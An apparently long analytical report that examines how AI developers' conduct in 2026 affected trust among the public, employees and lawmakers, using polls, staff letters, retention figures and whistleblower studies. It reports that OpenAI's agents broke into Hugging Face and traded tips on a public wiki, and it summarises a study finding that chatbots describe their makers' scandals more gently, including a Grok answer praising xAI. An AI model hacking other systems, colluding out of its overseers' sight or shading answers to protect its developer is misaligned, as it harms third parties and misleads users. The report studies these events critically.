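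Robinson's resignation matters more to OpenAI's safety credibility than most resignations do, because he oversaw reports that outsiders rely on. In the passages TechCrunch quoted, he criticised the company's pace and methods but did not say that any report was false. Readers of the reports have reason to worry about how much time the testers had, but no new reason to think they invented a result.

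Some people doubted Robinson's motives. Commenters quoted by 爱范儿 wanted everyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how much equity they had sold. Robinson acknowledged in the essay that he had hired a public relations firm, but said that the decision to speak was his alone. Neither point has much bearing on whether he was right about the lack of experienced safety engineers. OpenAI could rebut that claim by naming some, but Pusateri's statement, as Bot Mutiny quoted it, did not address it. In an interview with NPR a week after the essay, Robinson again said that the culture was broken (Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

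### The incident or its handling?

The dates suggest that people reacted first to the agents' actions and later to OpenAI's failure to disclose information. In late August, one of the investigators, writing about the models on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot". On September 9, Senator Richard Blumenthal sent OpenAI a letter asking how the company could have missed nearly 20,000 messages on public websites and whether it had kept information from METR (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026).

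The wiki incident is the best evidence that people were reacting to how OpenAI handled the incidents as well as to what its agents did. Using an old website to exchange tips is much less serious than breaking into a company's servers. If only the agents' behaviour had mattered, the wiki should have received far less attention than the Hugging Face breach, as it did in METR's report. But Reuters, Fortune and several politicians treated it as a major story, and much of what they wrote was about the secrecy.

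But complaints about handling had started well before September. By July 29, Fortune (2026) was describing heavy pressure on OpenAI to disclose more, and Ryan and Casar had asked about similar cases soon after the attack. OpenAI's August report was partly about its own conduct, since the company admitted to missed warnings. Concern about the agents also continued in September. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge academic who read some of the wiki messages for Reuters, was alarmed by the prospect of "vast colluding swarms" of AI and said little about disclosure. That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that OpenAI's managers needed to take responsibility for the hacks.

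OpenAI introduced Astra the same week as the wiki story, so some of the alarm may have been about a model that would be harder to monitor. The wiki was also the second incident the public had heard about in two months. A second incident suggests a pattern, so it would probably have worried people more than the first even if OpenAI had reported it immediately.

By October it was hard to separate the effect of the agents' behaviour from the effect of OpenAI's concealment. California's attorney general issued a subpoena and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry in the same few days as the Times report, the notice about 100 organisations and the firings. Each of those stories gave officials a reason to act, and inquiries of this kind usually take longer than a few days to prepare. Casar's reaction to the firings is easier to interpret, because no agent had done anything new, but he had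 been criticising OpenAI since the summer. The dates therefore show when officials began asking about concealment, but not how much less they would have distrusted OpenAI if it had told them about the wiki in July.

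## What public surveys show from 2023 to 2026

Reporters and politicians reacted within days to OpenAI's silence about the German wiki. Surveys could show whether the wider public reacted too, but only if pollsters asked the same question before and after, and few ask about AI companies by name. There was no earlier poll to compare with the one taken after OpenAI's 2023 board crisis. The most detailed published survey series ends in April 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in.

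### Trust in named brands

That series comes from Morning Consult, a polling company that asks people about thousands of brands every day. Respondents say whether they trust each brand to do the right thing "a lot", "some", "not much" or "not at all", or that they have no opinion. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) compared Americans' answers from April 2025 and April 2026. The table shows the change in net trust between those months, along with the levels for March and April 2026.

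| Brand | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Change in net trust over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 38% | 15% | 47% | +6.0 points |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | +1.4 |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | −2.2 |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | −5.0 |
| xAI | 9% | 11% | 80% | −5.5 |

Most of these changes are small. Morning Consult collects between 700 and 5,000 answers a month for each brand in each country. Even with 5,000 answers in both months, chance could move OpenAI's net trust by about 3 points and Anthropic's by about 2, so neither change is good evidence that opinion moved. xAI's fall is too large to be chance. Gemini's rise is probably also too large to be chance, unless the monthly samples had fewer than about 1,000 answers.

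After two and a half years of revelations about OpenAI, 44% of Americans had no view on whether to trust it, and 73% had no view on Anthropic. Among those with a view, 58% trusted OpenAI and 65% trusted Anthropic.

Net trust can also fall without anyone losing trust. Suppose 6% of Americans formed an opinion of OpenAI during the year, with 2% trusting it and 4% distrusting it. Net trust would drop by 2 points, about as much as it actually did, even though everyone who had trusted the company before would still trust it.

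The list mixes products with companies, since Gemini is a chatbot and OpenAI is a developer. Morning Consult tracks ChatGPT separately, and ChatGPT's net trust among Americans was 18, twice OpenAI's 9. People may like the product but doubt the company, or they may know ChatGPT better. Over the year, ChatGPT lost 1.4 points and OpenAI lost 2.2. If revelations about OpenAI had hurt the company much more than its product, the difference between those losses should have been larger.

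Results from other countries also suggest that something specific to America, and not just OpenAI's conduct, explains part of the fall in trust there. Net trust in ChatGPT rose by 4.6 points in Britain, 4.5 in Germany and 9.9 in India. Of the 15 countries that Laughlin compared, it fell only in the United States, Canada and Australia, though OpenAI had behaved the same way towards all 15. News coverage differed from country to country, but British readers could follow most of the same stories in the same language.

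Morning Consult also surveyed 1,048 Americans on May 6, 2026, about AI companies in general. Only 12% agreed that the companies' leaders are "generally credible and trustworthy", and 13% that the companies are upfront about the limits and risks of their products. But respondents seem to have agreed with few statements of any kind. Only 21% agreed that the companies' products keep getting better, which is plainly true. 28% said that untrustworthy people run the companies, so most respondents endorsed neither view of the leaders.

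### Reputation and party

Anthropic does much better in a poll that includes ratings only from the minority of Americans who know it. In the 2026 edition of Axios and Harris's yearly reputation ranking of the 100 companies most on Americans' minds, Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th. According to The Harris Poll, each respondent rated two companies they knew at least somewhat, on six aspects of reputation, and about 325 people rated each company.

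Partisan divisions over OpenAI have grown. In 2024 its score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by 2026 the gap was 12 points, compared with 1 point for Anthropic. Harris collected the ratings between February 13 and March 3, and most of the interviews had probably taken place before Trump attacked Anthropic on February 27. Anthropic's small gap is therefore weak evidence of how its refusal to drop its limits on military use affected partisan opinion.

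Harris attributes the wider split mainly to Democrats' worries about jobs and concentrated power and to the Trump administration's enthusiasm for AI, neither of which is a revelation about OpenAI. But those causes also apply to Anthropic, so they cannot fully explain why the gap opened for only one of the two companies. Each party's score for a company comes from fewer than 325 people, so a gap of a few points is unreliable, though a 12-point gap is large.

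### Are the companies responsible?

Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans in August 2024 and again in February 2026 how much confidence they had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". Both times, 59% had little or none, and the share giving each answer changed by no more than 2 points.

The flattering version of GPT-4o, Meta's leaked chatbot rules, Grok's praise of Hitler and OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics all came between those two surveys and had no visible effect on this measure. But Pew did not name any company, and its 2024 survey began three months after OpenAI's exit agreements became public, so the 2024 figure would already reflect any damage from them.

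Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but more than in 2023 or 2024. Trust fell most among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%. "Businesses" includes banks and supermarkets that use chatbots, so this is weak evidence about developers. Even so, the rise since 2023 suggests that the disclosures since November of that year did not badly damage trust in corporate AI generally.

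Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults in late March, three weeks after the ChatGPT boycott. The boycott had produced a sharp jump in uninstalls, but the broader complaint that businesses were not open enough about their use of AI was about as common as in April 2025, at 76%.

### After July 2026

No published survey appears to have used the same question to measure trust in a named AI developer before and after the Hugging Face break-in. Morning Consult surveys people daily, so it probably has the data, but its report stops in April.

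Several later polls asked about AI companies or their leaders only once. On September 25, YouGov asked Britons how much confidence they had in the companies' ability to control their models and prevent hacking. On November 13, it asked Americans how trustworthy they considered the leaders of major AI companies. Neither question seems to have been asked before. Around October 1, Hale (2026) reported in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five Britons were not fans of the big AI companies. That share is high, but it may have been just as high in June. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found tobacco and gambling firms far more unpopular.

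A survey published in August shows why such figures can be hard to interpret. According to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026), more than three in four Americans aged 18 to 34 did not trust Dario Amodei to act responsibly with AI, while roughly 70% distrusted Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg. Amodei did worse than Altman even though OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's computers the month before. Respondents were judging nine tech leaders by name, as TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) explained, and many had probably never heard of Amodei. Some may have said they did not trust him simply because they did not know who he was.

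The questions that pollsters repeated during this period were about AI as a technology. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that 42% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably in September, compared with 46% and 45% on October 1 to 5. News of the three dismissals, the notices to more than 100 organisations and David Robinson's resignation came out around those five days. AI became slightly more popular during what was arguably OpenAI's worst month, which suggests that the public did not hold OpenAI's conduct against AI as a whole.

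In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (October 8, 2026). Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five high-quality surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. The gap varied with the wording, which is another reason not to treat two different polls as a before-and-after comparison.

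### Why people use what they distrust

Many more Americans use AI now than in 2024. The share who told Morning Consult that they use chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. Pew Research Center found a similar rise, from a third of adults in 2024 to about half in 2026. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) puts weekly use at 65% in May 2026, up from 52% in early 2025.

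Trust rose along with use for most of 2025, then fell partway back while use kept growing. Morning Consult's average net trust for ten leading AI brands climbed from 6.2 in January 2025 to 12.1 in October, then slipped to 8.5 by April 2026. Grok's Hitler posts and the leak of Meta's rules both happened while the average was rising, although an average of ten brands could hide a loss at one or two of them.

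Trust in AI can fall while use rises, partly because most uses of a chatbot carry little risk and so require little trust. In a survey by YouGov (2026), 47% of Americans trusted AI at least a fair amount to provide accurate information, but only 23% trusted it to make ethical decisions. Someone who trusts AI for information but not for ethical decisions can reasonably ask a chatbot about train times and ignore its advice about a divorce.

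Users can also check the answers. Quinnipiac University found that 51% of Americans had used AI to research a topic, while 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time. These findings can be consistent if people check what AI tells them, as many do when they start with Wikipedia and then look at the sources, though Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at the university, called the contradiction "striking". Morning Consult found that more Americans trusted than distrusted themselves to use AI responsibly, by 16 points, while more distrusted than trusted AI companies to do so, by 14.

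Switching from ChatGPT to a rival over OpenAI's conduct also makes sense only if the user thinks the rival behaves better. People who distrust the whole industry don't think that, and nearly three-quarters of Americans have no opinion of Anthropic, the rival that gained the most attention from the boycott.

AI use may not be rising everywhere. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys of largely the same Americans, in February–March and June–July 2026. The share who had used AI almost every day in the past month fell from 22% to 16%, and the share who had not used it at all rose from 16% to 21%. Summer holidays might explain the decline, since students and office workers have less reason to use a chatbot in July.

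### Jobs, misinformation and other causes

Fear of job losses grew over the same period and is an obvious alternative explanation for any loss of trust. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Gallup asked a slightly different question, and its figure rose from 73% to 79%.

Anthropic (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025. Job loss was the most common fear, at 64%, followed by becoming dependent on AI for thinking, at 56%. Anthropic sells AI and has an interest in the result, because a survey about hopes and fears for the technology draws attention to what AI might do and away from how its developers behave. The finding about jobs is still credible because pollsters with no such interest agree with it.

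When Morning Consult offered people a list of criticisms of AI companies, 39% agreed that people had used the companies' products to spread misinformation and 38% that the products threaten jobs. Slightly fewer criticized the companies' conduct. A third said the companies dismiss or play down legitimate concerns about risk, and 31% said they put profit above the public good. Many Americans think badly of how these companies behave, but a general belief that companies put profit first could have sources other than revelations about their internal conduct, and most people hold it about other industries too.

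Laughlin suggests that the downturn after October 2025 reflected news of layoffs, deepfakes, and mental-health and privacy incidents involving chatbots. Average net trust among Democrats fell from more than 12 in October to 7.4 in April, while among Republicans it stayed near 18. Gallup, however, found the largest yearly drop in trust among Republicans, from 41% to 35%, so party does not fully explain the change. The two surveys may disagree because Gallup asked about businesses that use AI and Morning Consult asked about AI brands.

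Comparing brands is the best way to look for an effect of conduct, because causes that affect the whole industry should affect every brand to some extent. The comparison shows little effect. OpenAI had the longest list of revelations, but its net trust fell by only 0.9 points more than the average for the other nine brands. Google broke a promise about a safety report in the spring of 2025, yet Gemini gained more trust than any other brand. Most people probably never heard about the report, but millions used Gemini and saw it improve.

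Meta AI and xAI offer the closest thing to a direct comparison between revelations about conduct and product failures. Meta's worst episode of the year was the leak of its chatbot rules, and xAI's was Grok's praise of Hitler. Net trust fell by 5.0 points for Meta AI and 5.5 for xAI. These similar declines are weak evidence that the two kinds of episode do about equal damage, because Meta's chatbots had also misbehaved and opinions of xAI are hard to separate from opinions of Elon Musk.

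### How to isolate the effect of conduct

An experiment could separate these causes. Each participant would read one of four short articles about the same developer, chosen at random. Each article would describe either a minor or a serious fault in the developer's AI, which the company either disclosed promptly or covered up until a newspaper exposed it. The difference in trust between disclosure and cover-up of the same fault would measure the effect of conduct, and the difference between the minor and the serious fault would measure the effect of product quality.

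With about 1,500 people in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 35% in the share who trust the company. The researchers should ask separately about ability, integrity and benevolence, and question everyone again a month later, because whether distrust lasts is as important as whether it appears. The weakness of this design is that reading one article at a researcher's request isn't much like seeing headlines over a year.

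A panel survey, which interviews the same people repeatedly, would capture responses to real events. The Annenberg surveys show that this is practical: 1,241 of the summer respondents had also taken part in the spring, a retention rate of 93%. Following individuals also measures change more precisely. Opposition to local data centres rose by about 12 points, and the margin of error was roughly a quarter smaller when the researchers compared each person's two answers than when they compared the two samples.

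That rise shows that American opinion about AI can move quickly, so the flat results on corporate responsibility are probably not only due to polls failing to detect changes. Annenberg did not ask about AI companies. If it had, its summer interviews would have been an almost perfect baseline, because they ended on July 19, two days before OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. A future panel should ask about at least two developers, including one with no scandal for comparison, and should ask respondents whether they have heard the news. Even this design would be less conclusive than a randomized experiment, because people who follow AI closely may differ from the rest.

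### Chatbots that go easy on their makers

Some people will learn about a developer's conduct from the developer's own product. Finke and Casper (*Corporate Loyalty*, 2026) tested whether chatbots describe their makers' scandals more gently than other companies' scandals. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, then gave 206 negative news stories about seven companies to 21 models, three from each company. They used 25 kinds of request, such as asking whether the article was correct or how it reflected on the company. Other models rated how favourable each answer was on a scale of 1 to 5, without being shown which model had written it.

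Finke and Casper measured what they call partiality, or how much more favourably a company's models treat their maker than its rivals. They adjusted for how favourable each model is in general, how bad each story is, the type of request and the grader. A score of 0 means a company's models treat its scandals like anyone else's, while a score of 1 would mean they are entirely favourable to their maker and entirely unfavourable to its rivals.

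| Company | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The effect is clear for the top four and absent for the rest. It is modest, at roughly 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale for xAI and less than 0.15 for OpenAI. A single user would never notice a bias that small, but millions of users would all get answers biased in the same direction. Extreme cases are easier to spot. When Finke and Casper asked Grok 4.3 how a user should respond to a report that Grok had consulted Musk's posts before answering questions about Israel and Gaza, it replied "No changes needed" and praised xAI for its openness.

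The study does not establish why this happens. A company might train its models to protect its reputation, or it might cause the same result by accident, for example by training on documents its employees wrote. A model might also develop the tendency without either cause. Finke and Casper point out that Anthropic, in its published principles, asks Claude to be even-handed but also to be cautious about harming the company's reputation. The newest models from all four companies were the least partial. This could be a real improvement, or the models could be better at recognising a test.

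A model has no information about events after its training ended unless someone supplies it. In at least 23 answers, two Claude models treated accounts of such events as a possible test. One answer raised the question of "whether I'll credulously accept fabricated documents that cast Anthropic negatively". A user who pastes in a new story about a developer may therefore get an answer that casts more doubt on the story than on the company.

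It is unknown how much this protects trust, because Finke and Casper measured the models' answers, not what readers believed afterwards. They also gave the models each article, so they did not test whether a chatbot would mention a scandal unprompted. The polls so far show no sign of protection. xAI, which had the most partial models, lost the most trust in Morning Consult's series, while Gemini gained the most even though Google's models showed no partiality.

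## Employees: letters, departures and decisions to speak out

No published survey appears to track how much staff at AI developers trust their employers. Outsiders have to infer it from the letters employees sign, the jobs they move to and the reasons they give for leaving, all of which also depend on things other than trust.

### Five staff letters

| Date | Signatories | Share of staff | Demand |
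|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 747 at OpenAI | 97% | Reinstate Sam Altman and replace the board |
| June 2024 ("Right to Warn") | 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Under 1% | Protect employees who warn about risks |
| February 2026 ("We Will Not Be Divided") | Nearly 1,000 at Google and OpenAI | Under 1% of Google | Refuse the Pentagon's terms on surveillance and autonomous killing |
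| April 2026 (letter to Google's chief executive) | About 600, later about 1,000 | About 0.5% of Google | Refuse classified military work |
| July 2026 ("Pacing the Frontier") | 1,324 by early August, across several companies | On the first day, 9.8% of Anthropic, 3.3% of OpenAI, 1.9% of Google DeepMind | US support for tools that could slow AI development |

The letter signed by the largest share of staff, by a wide margin, backed a chief executive whose board had accused him of lacking candour. The letters against military use eventually drew more signatures, but from a far smaller share of staff.

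### Letters against military use

In late February 2026, Anthropic was refusing to drop its last two limits on military use of Claude. Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with the open letter "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked their own leaders to refuse the same demands. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* reported nearly 50 signatories from OpenAI and 175 from Google. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later reported more than 450, about half of whom gave their names. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* put the eventual total at close to 1,000. Separately, more than 100 of Google's AI staff asked its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for the same limits.

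OpenAI announced its Pentagon contract on February 27, and at least one senior employee resigned over it. Google followed two months later. In April its staff wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). They wanted Google to refuse all classified work because they saw no other way to guarantee that it avoided serious harm. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reported that about 20 directors and vice presidents signed the letter openly.

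Google signed anyway, for "any lawful purpose". *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) compares this with 2018, when several resignations and a petition signed by about 4,000 employees led Google to give up Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. The smaller number in 2026 could mean that fewer people objected, but organising had also become harder. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, said that layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining power and that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network.

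Many of Google's staff also did not know there was anything to sign. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the company had never clearly announced the negotiations or the contract internally, and that the deal felt as if it was done "in the dark". This complaint bears more directly on trust than an objection to military work does, because someone who approves of the contract could still resent learning about it from the press.

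In May, DeepMind employees in Britain asked Google to recognise two unions. Their demands included an independent ethics body, the right to refuse work on moral grounds and the return of a pledge against AI for weapons, which Google had removed from its website in February 2025. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 98% of those voting in one of the unions supported the bid. Only that union's members voted, so the result is weak evidence of opinion across DeepMind. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, said that Google had answered employees' concerns by encouraging them to trust its leaders.

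Liguori resigned publicly in October, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). A Google director had already left in June, saying management had lost its moral compass (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). The BBC spoke to several more DeepMind workers who had resigned or were leaving, according to *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (Slashdot, 2026).

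Alex Turner, a research scientist, gives the most detailed account in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). He says that he sent DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, a proposal for limits on government contracts, and that it went to policy staff and got no further. He also says senior managers had insisted Google would not sign. If so, they were wrong, though they may have believed it at the time. Turner tells readers that they cannot verify his characterisations and should weight them accordingly.

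### Pacing the Frontier

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that development could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing down together, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

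OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) names Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. Altman did not sign, according to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*, but he said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording (Axios' *1,200 AI workers call for a slowdown* (2026)). The 394 OpenAI employees who signed were therefore agreeing with their employer, not rebelling against it. That figure comes from Korbak and two colleagues, who gave it after OpenAI fired them. They also wrote that one of them, Jasmine Wang, had coined the term "pacing".

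The petition is more useful for interpreting the other letters. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduced estimates of the share of each company's staff who signed on the first day, based on LinkedIn headcounts. Fewer than one in ten Anthropic employees had signed, even though the chief executive had signed and the company approved. Most people evidently do not sign letters, even when signing carries no risk. The 99% of Google's staff who did not sign against the Pentagon contract may have supported the contract, opposed it or never heard of it.

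The signatories doubted that any company, including their own, would slow down by itself under competitive pressure. This is a form of distrust, but it is compatible with thinking the companies' leaders are honest. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI added that individual companies should not decide the pace of progress, and wanted them to be more open about how they train models and use them internally. Nate Soares, who leads a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, complained that the phrase "emerging risks" could mean a security breach to readers and the end of humanity to signatories. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous, but thought the ambiguity was necessary to get so many people to sign. The ambiguity also makes the signatures poor evidence of what any one signatory feared.

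### Who stays and who leaves

The best-known retention figures come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through LinkedIn profiles and uses the data to help companies it has invested in recruit. SignalFire (2025) measured how many new employees were still at their company two years after joining. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* says they joined between 2021 and early 2023. Zeki Data, a British talent-data company, counted how many researchers and engineers each company hired for every one who left. Nolan (2026) published the results in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

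| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per leaver (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 12 in spring 2023, about 2 in summer 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta (SignalFire's figure covers the whole company) | 64% | 3 in 2025 |

SignalFire also found that engineers were 8 times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1. If these are simple counts of people, company size explains part of the gap. For example, if OpenAI had three times as many engineers as Anthropic, and engineers at both companies were equally likely to switch, the ratio would be 3 to 1.

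The hiring ratios are even less reliable. Zeki put Anthropic at 22 hires for each employee who left, but OODA Loop's *Anthropic's Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War* reports a separate SignalFire count from 2025 of only 2.68. Such ratios are also higher at companies that are growing fast, whatever their staff think of them. Zeki estimated that research and engineering staff grew by about 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic. If 2025 was a typical year, Zeki's figures imply that roughly 14% of these staff at OpenAI and 4% at Anthropic left that year. The difference is smaller than the ratios suggest but still large, and SignalFire's retention figures also show Anthropic keeping more of its staff than OpenAI.

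Lost trust could be part of the reason, since the employees SignalFire followed at OpenAI lived through Altman's dismissal and the dispute over exit agreements. But there is no comparable figure from before November 2023, and SignalFire (2026) did not update the retention rates. OpenAI also kept slightly more of its new staff than Meta did, so its turnover was not unusual for a large technology company.

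Money is an obvious alternative explanation for departures. Current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that colleagues had left for large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, or for stock in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. They also mentioned low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. Some researchers disliked having to work on Gemini products, and DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. Contracts can also keep people from leaving, and Fortune (2025) reported that companies were using strict noncompete agreements to retain top researchers.

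Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% joined Anthropic, 21% Meta and 14% OpenAI. Someone leaving because of Google's Pentagon contract would be unlikely to choose OpenAI, which had signed a similar one. Anthropic's reputation for caution may have helped it attract people, but SignalFire attributed its popularity to researchers' autonomy, flexible work and engineers' liking for Claude. Dario Amodei said that Anthropic's employees had stayed even though he would not match Meta's offers. That suggests salary was not decisive, but they also held stock that could become very valuable.

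A single departure can be just as hard to interpret. Jeff Dean left Google in August 2026 to start a company. Turner thought Dean was honouring a pledge he had made in 2018, but acknowledged that no public information linked the departure to the Pentagon deal. Dean said his team had wanted the fun and freedom of a startup.

### What students said and where they applied

People entering the industry also show a gap between their stated concerns and their choices. In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. Respondents ranked what mattered to them in a job. Pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31 out of 7, and ethical concerns came last of the six named factors, at 5.01.

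Among the 90 respondents who were in their final year or had just graduated, 30% were concerned or strongly concerned about the military using their work, and 48% had no concern. Respondents thought that only 17% of their field shared the concern. They also underestimated how many of their peers felt strongly about privacy and users' mental health. If employees make the same mistake about their colleagues, some will keep quiet because they think they are alone. A letter with a public count of signatures could correct them.

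About 65% of respondents had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. The survey then showed respondents examples of how companies they had applied to had acted in ways that conflicted with the concerns respondents had stated. Only 55% said this made them less likely to apply. Others said that they needed the money, that every large company did such things or that somebody else would take the job.

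The sample was small, respondents were volunteers, and few of these jobs would have involved frontier AI. Students also have fewer choices than established researchers. A scientist's decision to stay despite offers from every major developer is better evidence of approval than a student's job application, unless leaving would cost the scientist a lot of unvested stock.

### What moved 30 whistleblowers

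In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases dated from 1978 to 2020 and came from 15 industries, but none involved AI companies. For each case, they used interviews and news reports to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation and the wrongdoing, giving a range where the evidence was unclear.

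| Motive or deterrent | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Moral concern | At least 87% |
| Grudge | At least 33% |
| Financial gain | 27% |
| Fear of retaliation | 43–83% |
| Fear of losing social standing | 47–77% |
| Doubt that anyone would act on the report | 40–83% |

At least a fifth of these whistleblowers must have had both a moral motive and a grudge, because the two shares add up to 120%. A critic's resentment of a company is therefore not proof that their moral concern is false.

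Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo likewise each took their concerns to a chief executive before going public. Employees who doubt that anyone would act already lack trust in their managers, so their silence may reflect distrust rather than contentment. The fear of retaliation was also realistic, since 57–67% of the whistleblowers suffered it.

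Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only famous people whose reports succeeded. The sample cannot show which motives make someone speak, because it leaves out people who saw the same wrongdoing and said nothing. Beri and Baker partly compensated by looking for information about colleagues who had stayed silent.

### Which insiders to believe

Public criticism of AI developers comes from a similarly unrepresentative group. People who have left can speak more freely than current staff, who have jobs and unvested stock to lose. In April 2025, twelve people from OpenAI asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit, and all of them were former employees (Fortune). Korbak and colleagues wrote that the October 2026 firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

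Departures also change the share of remaining employees who trust a company's leaders. Suppose 800 of 1,000 employees trust the leaders and 200 do not. If half of the 200 leave, the share rises from 80% to 89%, although nobody has changed their mind. A developer could therefore truthfully report that trust among its staff was higher after a scandal than before.

The people described here who publicly explained leaving OpenAI or Google objected to their leaders' priorities, to assurances that proved wrong or to military contracts. None cited a faulty model. This supports the prediction that conduct matters more to employees than product failures do. But engineers can often fix a fault they find, while they cannot change a contract their chief executive has signed. Reporters are also more interested in a resignation over principle than in one over a bug.

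Insiders are often the best available judges of a company's conduct. They know which tests a team skipped and which warnings executives ignored, and outsiders rarely do. But their knowledge is uneven. A DeepMind researcher who didn't know about the Pentagon contract could honestly have given a favourable account of how open Google was with its staff.

Employees' testimony deserves more weight when it is first-hand and specific, when the speaker risks something by giving it, and when it matches other independent accounts. It deserves less, but shouldn't be dismissed, when the speaker works for a competitor, repeats what a colleague said or offers only a general verdict on the culture. In June 2024 Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the press was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied, according to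 Platformer. This was weak evidence, but the claim became much harder to dismiss two years later, when Rosie Campbell, who had also worked at OpenAI, gave a similar account under oath.

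## Lawmakers and regulators: from letters to lawsuits

An employee can tell outsiders that a company skipped a safety test, but usually only an official can force the company to hand over its testing records. Since 2024, American officials have gone from writing to OpenAI to suing it. Their documents show how much they were reacting to the company's conduct rather than the behaviour of its models.

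### The complaint and letters of 2024

On July 1, 2024, a group of anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. An SEC rule forbids companies to stop people from reporting possible securities violations. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements with staff made no exception for such reports, required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made them give up the rewards that the SEC pays for useful tips. These alleged terms were more serious than the ban on criticism in OpenAI's exit agreements, because they could keep information from the government as well as the public. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to report. The SEC does not appear to have penalised the company.

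Later that month, five senators led by Brian Schatz asked Sam Altman whether OpenAI was keeping its promise to provide computing power for safety research, whether it would stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements, and how its staff could raise concerns. In August Senator Chuck Grassley asked for copies of the agreements. The senators were responding to OpenAI's conduct. Schatz's group also asked about testing and cybersecurity, but did not complain that a model had harmed anyone. The letters had no legal force, so OpenAI could decide how fully to answer.

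### Two whistleblower clauses in California

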